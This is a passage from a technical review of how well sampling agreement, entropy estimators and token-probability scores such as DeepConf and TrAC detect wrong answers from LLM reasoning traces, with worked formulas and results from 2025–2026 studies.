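On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree because of an option's position in the list. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 people collected for a graduate course. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without reasoning training, had an agreement of 0.8 or more on 77% of the questions, and 48% of its answers to those questions were wrong.

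To test how much of this was due to position, Ding ran 48 questions with the answer options in their original order and in two random orders. If a model chooses by content, the same answer text should win in every order, even when its letter changes. The winning text stayed the same on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which text was there. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, though with 48 questions the intervals overlap. Sampling 50 times in one fixed order would show high agreement without revealing these position effects.

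Ding also tested three Claude models that do reason before answering, with ten samples on each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. But its overall accuracy in this test was only 58%, far below what models of its generation usually score on GPQA Diamond, so the choice of questions or the set-up probably inflates the error rate.

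Position can't easily account for Althoubi's results, since the open-ended mathematics problems have no options and the index rose there too.

Shuffling the options before each sample and counting votes by content is an easy remedy for positional agreement, because a preference for a letter then shows up as disagreement. Shuffling does not expose errors of content. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports tests of twelve models on 1,700 questions, each with its options in eight different orders. Depending on the model, 12% to 27% of the questions got the same wrong answer in all eight orders.

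### The guessing ceiling

Multiple-choice tests make agreement look worse for another reason. Some right answers are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out how much this costs. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy and $c$ the chance of guessing right, and suppose the model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then $a=K+(1-K)c$, which gives

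$$K=\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

A perfect signal would rank every known answer above every wrong one, but lucky guesses would beat wrong answers only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{K}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond, where $c$ is 0.25. That makes $K$ 0.181, so 47% of its right answers came from knowledge and 53% from luck, and the AUROC ceiling is 0.47 + 0.53/2 = 0.735. The measured AUROC of agreement was 0.605, which looks less weak against this ceiling than against the usual maximum of 1.

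All sixteen combinations of model and multiple-choice benchmark fell below their ceilings, by at least 0.094. The formula isn't a strict limit, because it assumes that models guess evenly among the options. A model that reliably chooses a tempting wrong option gets fewer right answers by luck than the formula predicts, so more of its right answers come from knowledge and the true ceiling is higher. The repeated errors described above are of this kind. The calculation is most useful as a reason not to compare AUROC between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

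### How well agreement ranks answers overall

Agreement is nonetheless informative on average. Althoubi measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 for entropy over eight answers, using the same samples in which errors concentrated. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and got lower but still useful AUROCs with eight samples: 0.79 in mathematics, 0.76 in science and engineering, and 0.71 in the humanities.

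Reasoning seems to make agreement a somewhat weaker signal. On MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement for Qwen3-8B was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. It was also lower with reasoning on at 32B and on the other four benchmarks pooled, though Althoubi cautions that no single benchmark shows this drop clearly. Del and colleagues likewise found that agreement in gpt-oss-20b was a weaker signal under extended reasoning than under short answers with the same total number of tokens.

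Agreement between traces can have a good AUROC and still leave errors that are unanimous. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with eight traces for each, and gets 80 right. All eight traces agree on 72 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The other 8 right and 16 wrong answers all have the same lower level of agreement. AUROC is then 0.85. Accepting only unanimous answers keeps 76 questions and cuts the error rate from 20% to about 5%, a large improvement for a method that needs only the text of the answers. But the four remaining errors have the same score as the 72 right answers, so no stricter threshold on agreement can remove them.

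## How many long traces does it take to estimate answer entropy?

Most of the agreement results above rest on eight or ten traces per question, which is a small sample. Suppose a model reaches its most common answer with probability $p$. The share of $N$ independent traces that end in that answer has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For $p=0.7$ and eight traces, the standard error of the common answer's observed frequency is 0.16. All eight traces give the common answer about 6% of the time, and half or fewer give it about 19% of the time, so the same model can look certain or undecided on the same question by chance. An answer with a probability of 10% is missing from all eight traces 43% of the time ($0.9^8$).

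Small samples also inflate agreement, because it is measured for whichever answer happens to lead in the sample. If a model splits evenly between two answers, its true agreement is 0.5, but the measured agreement averages 0.64 with eight traces and 0.75 with two.

### Why the measured entropy is too low

The usual way to measure answer entropy is to put the observed shares straight into the entropy formula. Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate, and on average it is too low. Take two traces from the evenly split model. Half the time they agree and the estimate is 0. Half the time they differ and it is 0.69 nats. The average is 0.35, while the true entropy is 0.69. For $m$ possible answers and $N$ traces, a standard approximation puts the shortfall at

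$$\frac{m-1}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

The approximation is poor for two traces but reasonable for eight. Suppose that on the greatest common divisor question a model answers 21 with probability 0.7, and 1, 3 and 7 with probability 0.1 each. The true entropy is 0.94 nats. For eight traces, the approximation gives an average estimate of 0.75 nats, and the exact average is 0.72. In 85% of eight-trace samples, at least one of the three wrong answers never appears.

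Here is what more precision costs for this model if each trace takes 10,000 tokens:

| Traces | Tokens | Standard error of the share for 21 | Chance of missing a given 10% answer | Average entropy estimate (true value 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 0.32 | 81% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 0.16 | 43% | 0.72 |
| 32 | 320,000 | 0.08 | 3% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.003% | 0.93 |

The low bias matters less when ranking questions by entropy than when applying a fixed threshold. Entropy is underestimated most for questions with many possible answers, but they usually still rank above the others. However, a threshold tuned on five traces per question will reject more questions when used with twenty, even though the model hasn't changed.

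### Traces that never finish

Every system limits the length of a trace, and a trace that hits the limit may have no answer to count. The easy option is to drop it. But if $a$ is the answer a trace would have reached, the remaining traces estimate

$$p(a\mid x,\text{finished})=p(a\mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{finished}\mid a,x)}{p(\text{finished}\mid x)}$$

The distribution of answers among finished traces equals $p(a\mid x)$ only if a trace's chance of finishing doesn't depend on its answer. Suppose six of ten traces reach the answer 21 within 5,000 tokens, and the other four would reach 1 after about 15,000. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, all four drop out and agreement rises from 60% to 100%. Running more traces doesn't help, because the limit keeps excluding the longer traces that would answer 1.

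Dropping long traces will probably make a model look more certain than it is, because they tend to be wrong more often. It can also make the model look less certain, if the long traces are the ones that reach the common answer. It is safer to count "unfinished" as a separate answer, which keeps agreement at 60% in the example.

### Two traces or eight?

Del and colleagues also measured how much confidence estimates improve with more traces. They tested gpt-oss-20b at high effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The 17 tasks included three in mathematics, eight in science and engineering, and six in a group covering humanities, law and business. For each question they generated ten traces of up to 60,000 tokens, then repeatedly drew subsets of up to eight. They discarded outputs in the wrong format, which would include any trace that ran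 out of tokens before answering.

Each trace ended with an answer and a stated confidence. The study compares agreement, the average stated confidence $\bar c$ of the traces behind the winning answer, and a combination of the two:

$$s=\tfrac12\,(\text{agreement})+\tfrac12\,\bar c$$

These are the AUROCs, averaged over models and tasks:

| Signal and number of traces | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
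|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combination, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combination, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, combining the two signals from two traces works better than using either signal alone from eight traces. At 10,000 tokens per trace, that takes 20,000 tokens instead of 80,000. Increasing the number of traces from two to eight while still combining the signals adds 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other two groups.

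The combination probably works so well because two traces can only give an agreement of 1 or 0.5, which leaves most questions tied. Stated confidence breaks the ties. This would also explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC over a wide range of weights. They offer a similar explanation, that the two signals rank questions quite differently with few traces, especially in mathematics, and become more alike as traces are added.

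They suggest that the gains are largest in mathematics because developers optimize reasoning models most heavily for it, though they say they did not isolate the cause. The results for single subjects make this less clear. With two traces, the combination reached 0.865 in engineering, above the 0.855 on the multiple-choice mathematics questions. It reached 0.843 in business, which involves a lot of calculation, but only 0.654 in law. The relevant difference may therefore be whether a question needs calculation.

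The mathematics average also gives AIME a third of the weight, although AIME supplies only 60 of the 2,730 questions. For gpt-oss-20b on AIME, agreement with five traces had an AUROC of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.23, which is too imprecise to be very informative. Without AIME, the combination from two traces averages 0.816 in mathematics, effectively tied with the 0.812 for stated confidence from eight, but it uses a quarter as many traces. The error bars for eight traces are also too narrow everywhere, since any two draws of eight from the same ten traces share at least six.

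### Correcting the entropy for answers not yet seen

Another way to save traces is to get a better entropy estimate from the ones already paid for. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a method from ecology, where the problem is to estimate how many species a survey missed. If $f_1$ answers appeared exactly once among $N$ samples, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of probability that belongs to answers already seen, is

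$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{N}$$

The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks each observed share $\hat p_i$ by this coverage. It then divides each term by the chance that an answer of that size would appear in the sample at all, so that the rare answers that did appear also stand in for the ones that didn't:

$$\hat H=-\sum_i\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\ln(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^N}$$

Suppose eight traces from the model with four possible answers give the answer 21 six times and the answers 1 and 3 once each. The plug-in entropy estimate is 0.74 nats. Two answers appeared only once, so $\hat C$ is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 1.14. The true value is 0.94, so the plug-in estimate is 0.20 too low and the corrected one is 0.20 too high. The corrected estimate is less biased on average, but it depends heavily on one or two rare answers.

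McCabe and colleagues tested this on short answers from ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters, treating the entropy from 100 samples as the true value. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, ten samples gave a mean squared error of 1.68 with the plug-in estimate, 1.06 with Chao–Shen and 0.80 with their own variant, which also uses how similar the answers are in meaning.

But estimating entropy more accurately barely helps to find wrong answers. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes a newer correction and compares it with several others on five ordinary models and six datasets. Five corrected estimators, including the new one, had average AUROCs within about 0.0006 of each other, though all five beat the plug-in estimate. The best method overall estimated the number of different meanings instead of entropy. The corrections mostly keep the questions in the same order, so AUROC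 hardly changes. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which also corrects for unseen answers, reports gains mainly at the smallest sample sizes.

These coverage corrections also do nothing when all the traces agree. In that case $f_1$ is 0, the estimated coverage is 100% and the entropy is still 0. (The exception is a single trace, where the formula breaks down.)

### A Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian estimate avoids treating a few matching answers as proof of certainty. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from a prior belief about the answer distribution, update it with the observed counts and report the average entropy under the updated belief. With $K$ possible answers, counts $c_j$, a Dirichlet prior of strength $\alpha$ and the digamma function $\psi$, this is

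$$\mathbb E[h]=\psi(K\alpha+N+1)-\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{K\alpha+N}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1)$$

With two possible answers ($K=2$) and $\alpha=1$, the entropy estimate is 0.46 nats after two matching traces and 0.28 nats after eight. The plug-in estimate is 0 in both cases. In practice $K$ is unknown, so the method learns a distribution over it from 200 training prompts.

On three ordinary models and four question-answering datasets, the Bayesian estimate had an average AUROC of 0.75 with two samples, compared with 0.68 for the plug-in estimate. With five samples, the averages were 0.78 and 0.76. When Ciosek and colleagues also let the method take more samples for harder questions, it needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC.

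These savings may not carry over to reasoning models. The method also uses the probability of each sampled text as a minimum for the probability of its meaning, and Ciosek and colleagues call this step key to their results. If a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, one sample shows that the answer Paris has a probability of at least 0.5. But the probability of a 10,000-token trace is effectively zero, so the minimum is too, and the estimate then depends only on the prior and the counts.

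### Branching from a shared beginning

A system can keep the first part of one trace and sample several endings instead of writing every trace from the start. If it branches halfway through a 10,000-token trace, each extra answer takes 5,000 tokens. But the branches share the first half, so if the model wrote 157 instead of 147 there, every branch contains the mistake.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between branches in whether they reach a given answer. Then $n$ branches are worth

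$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent traces. Eight branches from the halfway point cost 45,000 tokens, which would buy four and a half independent traces. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only 1.8. Branching at this point is the better purchase only if $\rho$ is below about 0.11, so it has to happen early, before the trace has settled much.

The choice of branches also matters. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) start with the trace that takes the most probable token at every position. They then go back to the most probable alternative they haven't tried, complete the text from there and repeat. With eight completions on GSM8K, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 44% accuracy with this method, compared with 41% with ordinary sampling.

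However, the method does not sample at random, so the share of branches ending in an answer no longer estimates that answer's probability. It also abandons a branch once ten tokens in a row match a sibling. Li and colleagues found that over 85% of the abandoned branches would have reached the same answer as the sibling, so this saves tokens but also removes votes for that answer. The remaining votes may be fine for picking an answer, but their shares are hard to use as a measure of confidence. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) branches only where the next-token distribution is spread out, and reports a better AUROC for the resulting entropy than for several traditional measures.

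Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, preserve the probabilities by sampling continuations at random and weighting each one by the probability of the token it starts from. They did this on 100 multiple-choice questions, at every token for Llama-3-8B and every sentence for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The noise shrank almost exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, as the standard error formula predicts. With enough samples, the answer distribution stayed nearly flat along most of the trace and changed sharply at a few points.

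Because of those flat stretches, samples from neighboring positions can be combined. Bigelow and colleagues locate the sharp changes and pool the counts between them. For the reasoning model, pooling made five samples per position as accurate as about 25 without pooling, and 30 as accurate as about 93, but at 100 it added almost nothing. Scoring one answer this way still takes a lot of computation, as the full dataset took 1.77 billion tokens, or almost nine million per question and model. The reasoning model's continuations were limited to 1,536 tokens. Pooling did slightly worse than the raw counts around the largest changes, where precision matters most.

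### Asking again from a finished trace

The cheapest alternative to a second trace is to ask for the answer again at the end of the first. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, do this once per trace:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer, and the system saves the token probabilities.
2. The system takes the finished trace without its answer, adds a marker that ends the thinking and the words "The final answer is", and lets the model write up to 16 more tokens, always choosing the most probable one.
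3. It records whether the new answer matches the original, along with four measures of how probable the new answer's tokens were.
4. It summarizes the token probabilities and entropies along the original trace in 27 further numbers.
5. A logistic regression turns all 32 numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, a model solves 3(*x* − 2) = 24. It correctly derives 10 in its trace but then copies an intermediate value, 8, as its answer. When asked again, it answers 10, and the mismatch lowers the score.

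Unlike self-consistency, the regression has to learn its weights from answers already marked right or wrong. Yu and colleagues trained and tested it on separate questions, using six reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks. The regression's average AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.878 for agreement between eight traces. The regression was ahead on three benchmarks, and agreement was slightly ahead on the other two. Asking again added 2% to the running time. Eight traces took only 2.4 times as long as one because they ran in parallel, but they use about eight times as many tokens.

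Re-asking by itself does not beat eight traces. The five numbers from the second answer reached 0.834 after training, and the 27 from the original trace reached 0.789. Asking for the answer with no trace gave 0.734, so part of the signal is how easy the question is. Outside mathematics, on five pairings of a model with a science or date-reasoning task, re-asking scored 0.685 and agreement scored 0.791.

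The weights transfer fairly well within mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.884 on models left out of the training. Re-asking also helps when all eight traces agree, since agreement then can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. All eight agreed on 7,485 questions, more than half of the total, and 243 of those answers were wrong. On these questions, the numbers from re-asking had an AUROC of 0.839.

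However, the second answer matched the first on 87.6% of correct traces but only 24.7% of incorrect ones, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that a finished trace nearly determines its answer. Qwen3-8B also solved only 79% of the MATH-500 problems, while Althoubi measured about 95% for the same model with longer traces. Perhaps many of the wrong traces ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. If so, TrAC is partly detecting unfinished traces, which is easier than detecting finished ones that are wrong.

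Even when it works, re-asking measures only the uncertainty that remains after one trace, $H(A\mid R,x)$, and not the uncertainty between traces, $I(A;R\mid x)$. If the model is asked again after the trace with the 157 slip, it will very probably repeat its answer of 1, even if nine out of ten other traces would have reached 21. The regression might still give the trace a low score, but only because similar-looking traces were often wrong in its training data. A second full trace would probably have ended in 21, but it would have taken thousands of tokens instead of 16.

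## Can token probabilities along one trace separate good traces from bad?

The 27 numbers that Yu and colleagues took from the original trace had an AUROC of 0.789 without asking the model again, so token probabilities along a trace do help predict whether its answer is right. Simpler scores don't need a trained regression, and they take almost no extra computation if the provider returns token probabilities.

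### Scoring a single token

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, define token confidence at position $i$ as the negative mean log-probability of the $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

A low average log-probability over the top $k$ tokens indicates high confidence because probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. With $k=3$, the negative of this average is (0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61)/3 = 3.08 for the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.92 + 1.20 + 1.20)/3 = 1.11 for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

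The formula does not depend on which token the model wrote, so the confidence is still 3.08 if sampling picks one of the two 1% tokens. Fu and colleagues use $k=20$, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses $k=5$ to save storage on long traces.

Token entropy, $H_i=-\sum_j P_i(j)\ln P_i(j)$, weights each logarithm by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens contribute little. It is 0.11 nats for the first distribution and 1.09 for the second. The two measures differ most when the model is nearly certain. If the top probability rises from 0.98 to 0.999 and the other two tokens split the rest equally, entropy falls only from 0.11 to 0.01, but token confidence rises from 3.08 to 5.07. An average of token confidence therefore depends partly on how unlikely the other tokens were at positions where the model was nearly certain.

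Self-certainty, from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), takes this further. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$ to the model's distribution:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,P_i)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal V|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\ln\bigl(|\mathcal V|\,P_i(v)\bigr)$$

This equals token confidence with $k=|\mathcal V|$, minus the constant $\ln|\mathcal V|$. Every token has the same weight, so with a vocabulary of 150,000 the score depends almost entirely on tokens the model is very unlikely to generate. A uniform distribution scores 0, which gives the score a sensible zero point that token confidence lacks. With $k=20$, token confidence is 3.0 for an even split between 20 tokens but 11.5 for an even split over 100,000. Next-token distributions are rarely that flat, so the lack of a zero point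 probably matters little in practice.

### From thousands of tokens to one number

The simplest score for a whole trace is the mean token confidence. Fu and colleagues argue that a mean hides local trouble, because a long confident stretch can outweigh a short doubtful one. They therefore average over a sliding window of $n$ tokens, typically 2,048, and look at the worst windows:

$$C_{G_i}=\frac1n\sum_{t=i-n+1}^{i}C_t,\qquad C_{\text{least}}=\min_i C_{G_i}$$

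Take a trace of 20,000 tokens with a token confidence of 16 everywhere, except for 1,000 consecutive tokens in the middle where it is 10. The scores come out as follows:

| Score | What it averages | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The whole trace | 15.7 |
| Lowest window | The single worst window | 13.1 |
| Worst tenth | The worst 10% of windows | 13.3 |
| Tail | The last 2,048 tokens | 16.0 |

The doubtful stretch affects the lowest-window score most and does not affect the tail score. Fu and colleagues include the tail because they observed that reasoning often gets worse towards the end of a long trace, where the conclusion is.

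Even the lowest window average falls noticeably only when the model is uncertain over a fairly long stretch of tokens. Suppose the model is uncertain between 147 and 157 in the greatest common divisor example, and token confidence drops from 16 to 5 at that one digit. The average over the 2,048-token window falls by 11/2,048, or about 0.005. If the model writes 157 with no drop in confidence, the average doesn't fall.

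The lowest-window score also depends on trace length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* points out that a trace shorter than the window is scored by its overall mean. A longer trace has more windows, so it has more chances of a low one.

### DeepConf: filtering and weighting the votes

Fu and colleagues use these scores to improve voting, in a method they call DeepConf. (An online version also stops weak traces early to save tokens.) The offline version generates all the traces for a question, scores each one, keeps the top 10% or 90%, and takes a vote in which each remaining trace $t$ counts in proportion to its confidence $C_t$:

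$$V(a)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept}}C_t\,\mathbf 1[a_t=a]$$

They tested five open reasoning models on four sets of competition mathematics with 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025). Three of the models (DeepSeek-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) also took GPQA Diamond, which makes 23 pairs of model and benchmark. For every problem they generated 4,096 traces, then repeatedly drew 512 of them and voted. These are the average accuracies by model when tail confidence supplies the scores:

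| Model | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 80.9% | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.3% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| All 23 pairs | 83.0% | 83.2% | 84.5% |

Weighting votes without filtering traces barely improves accuracy. It averages 83.0% to 83.2% across the scores Fu and colleagues tried, compared with 83.0% for a plain vote. Filtering helps more, but about four fifths of the total gain in the table comes from DeepSeek-8B, which is Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Keeping the top 10% of traces improves accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points across the other four models.

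The best-known results also come from very small sets of questions. DeepSeek-8B rose from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT 2025, which is about four more problems out of 30. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b rose from 97.0% to 99.9%, or about one more problem. Qwen3-8B fell from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025, and gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 draws of traces, so luck in sampling traces explains little of these changes. But every draw used the same problems, and the results might differ on other problems.

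The choice of score matters less than you would expect from the case against the mean. Keeping the top 10% of traces by mean confidence gives an average accuracy of 83.9%. Scoring by the worst tenth of the trace gives 84.0%, by the lowest window 83.5% to 84.4% depending on its length, and by the tail about 84.5%. The clearest difference is between the end of a trace and the beginning, since filtering by the first tenth of the tokens lowers accuracy to 81.9%. Fu and colleagues say this is because the early tokens mostly restate the problem and explore.

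### Why filtering changes votes that weighting leaves alone

A confidence-weighted vote can only overturn a plain one if the confidences differ enough to outweigh the gap in vote counts. Suppose traces with the right answer have an average confidence of 16.5 and traces with the most common wrong answer have 15. If those are the only two answers, the right one needs more than 15/(15 + 16.5) = 47.6% of the traces to win. A 10% difference in confidence therefore changes the result only when the plain vote is nearly tied.

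A small difference in average confidence between right and wrong traces can have a large effect on filtering, which keeps only the most confident traces. Suppose 205 of 512 traces are right and the other 307 share one wrong answer. If the 51 most confident traces include 30 right ones and 21 wrong ones, the filtered vote picks the right answer, which had only 40% of the original votes.

If the most confident traces share a mistake, filtering by confidence removes the votes that would have corrected it. With lowest-window scores on the four mathematics sets, keeping the top 10% of traces raised accuracy in 12 of 20 cases and lowered it in 8, with changes ranging from +9.4 to −4.7 points. Keeping the top 90% was much safer but raised accuracy by only 0.17 points on average.

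Filtering this hard also requires many traces. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, 512 traces come to about 12 million tokens per question. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 traces per question, so a 10% filter left only about 13 votes. DeepConf-style scores barely changed the majority vote there, except under the 10% filter, which performed worse than in the original study. The paper attributes this to having fewer traces.

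*Adapter Thickets* (2026) tests filtering more carefully, at 160 votes. It filters samples by mean log-likelihood and chooses how many to keep by cross-validation. The samples came from a base model and three set-ups trained by reinforcement learning. Filtering gained 0.4 to 0.5 points over a plain vote in three of the four. In the fourth, whose errors were the most correlated, it raised accuracy in six settings, lowered it in six and made no difference in four. Right answers had a higher median likelihood than wrong ones in all four set-ups, so likelihood carried some information about correctness even where filtering didn't help the vote.

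Outside mathematics, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best DeepConf variant and 43.2% for majority voting on WebArena-Lite, a set of website tasks. The comparison used ten samples, so it is weak evidence about filtering with hundreds.

### The shape of the signal

All of these scores throw away the order of the tokens, apart from where a window falls. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, treat uncertainty along the trace as a time series and summarize its shape. They compute three measures at every token:

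- the entropy of the distribution
- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token, which is highest when $p$ is one half
- the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's parameters, which estimates how much $p$ would change if training had ended with slightly different weights

The paper computes each measure once for the next token and once for the model's eventual answer, which gives six series per trace. It summarizes each series with five numbers: the means over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a fitted straight line, and how well that line fits ($r^2$). A logistic regression learns to predict correctness from these 30 numbers, which the paper calls an uncertainty trace profile.

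On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the regression's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 across five models and averaged 0.77, while self-certainty averaged 0.64. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the regression averaged 0.64 and self-certainty 0.58. The five numbers from next-token entropy alone averaged 0.72 on GSM8K, so most of the regression's performance there doesn't require the compute-heavy gradients or the second pass for the answer.

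The comparison is tilted toward the profile, because its regression trains on marked answers from the same model and dataset, while self-certainty uses none. Even so, the profile did no better than self-certainty on GSM8K for one of the two reasoning models, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 (0.727 against 0.728). For the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces, the profile scored 0.786 and self-certainty 0.703.

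Uncertainty is generally higher in wrong traces and falls less as the trace proceeds. How closely the uncertainty follows a straight line is a less dependable signal. Right traces follow a line more closely than wrong ones in Llama 3.1 but less closely in the reasoning models, so a rule based on this fit and learned on an ordinary model could favor wrong traces on a reasoning model.

Grünefeld and colleagues also got an AUROC of up to 0.801 from only the first 300 tokens. This may not show that errors can be detected early, because an ordinary model's solution to a grade-school problem may not be much longer than 300 tokens. The reasoning models' traces were short too, since the researchers forced an answer after 2,048 tokens. The experiment also has just one trace per question, produced by always taking the most probable token, so a score that only tracks question difficulty would do well.

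One of their examples shows how hard it is to locate a mistake this way. A question asks how much more likely one die result is than another, with probabilities of 50% and 25%. The expected answer is the difference, 25%, but the model takes the ratio and answers 200%. When it commits to the ratio, the gradient measure rises to about 2.4 times its local average. However, the trace has many earlier peaks with no visible error, and the largest are at the opening and the "Final Answer" heading.

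### A few pivotal tokens

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, score a trace by its most uncertain tokens, wherever they are, rather than by sliding windows. They compare a trace to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Most tokens continue a phrase or a calculation in an obvious way, so averaging over all of them dilutes the signal from the few where the reasoning could have gone elsewhere. Those few are often forking tokens, like "wait" or "maybe", where the next-token distribution is spread out.

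For Qwen3-32B, with traces averaging over 7,000 tokens, they kept only the 100 most uncertain positions. The AUROCs are averages over eight tasks:

| Measure | Whole trace | 100 most uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the written tokens | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Self-certainty | 0.65 | 0.70 |

So using about 1% of the tokens works better, on average, than using all of them. On competition mathematics, though, the AUROC of entropy fell from 0.92 to 0.70. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, and self-certainty stayed at 0.82 with or without the selection. With ten tokens instead of 100, the log-probability score was worse than the whole-trace average for both models (0.74 against 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.71 against 0.72 for Qwen3-32B).

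The results support the idea that uncertainty is concentrated in a few places, but they don't show that the reasoning goes wrong there. Some of the 100 tokens will reflect only a choice of wording, such as "so" or "therefore". Part of the gain may also come from trace length, because the 100 most uncertain tokens out of 10,000 will usually be more uncertain than the top 100 out of 1,000, even if the model is equally uncertain throughout.

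### The 280 tests of weighted voting

Althoubi also used the eight traces per question to test vote weighting. Six methods each weight votes by a single signal: a probe, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement or the number of hedging words. A seventh uses a fitted combination of all six signals. Seven methods, eight models and five benchmarks make 280 combinations.

Weighted voting did not significantly beat plain majority voting in any comparison after a correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce up to 14. The two methods gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

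The two studies agree on weighting, although this result seems to contradict DeepConf. When two votes give different answers, at most one is right, so the plain vote was right in at most 43.7% of those 1,010 decisions. Weighting therefore gained at least 127 right answers, or about 0.2 percentage points overall. Fu and colleagues found gains of 0.0 to 0.2 points. An effect of that size is far too small to reach significance on benchmarks of 83 to 500 problems, so the 280 tests are better evidence that weighting hardly matters than that it has no effect.

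With eight traces, the weights were also unlikely to change the result. To overturn a five-to-three vote, the three traces need average weights at least two thirds higher than the five. Weighting by agreement can never overturn a vote, because it gives the most weight to the answer that is already winning.

Althoubi acknowledges that the tests don't cover filtering, and the top 10% of eight traces would be less than one trace. The tests also don't cover scores like tail confidence, because the entropy and log-probability weights come from the answer tokens, where little uncertainty remains after a trace. The results therefore don't count against DeepConf's gains from filtering hundreds of traces. Those gains are open to doubt because the benchmarks are small and the gains depend on one model.

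*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the 280 tests. It weights votes by how confidence changes along the trace, without filtering, and reports an average accuracy 5.4 points above majority voting. Weighting by mean confidence gained only 0.6 points in the same experiments. This may be because the change in confidence can be near zero for one trace and large for another, so using it as a weight would act more like a filter than using weights that all lie between, say, 14 and 18. The gains were largest on AIME 2025, which again has only 30 problems.

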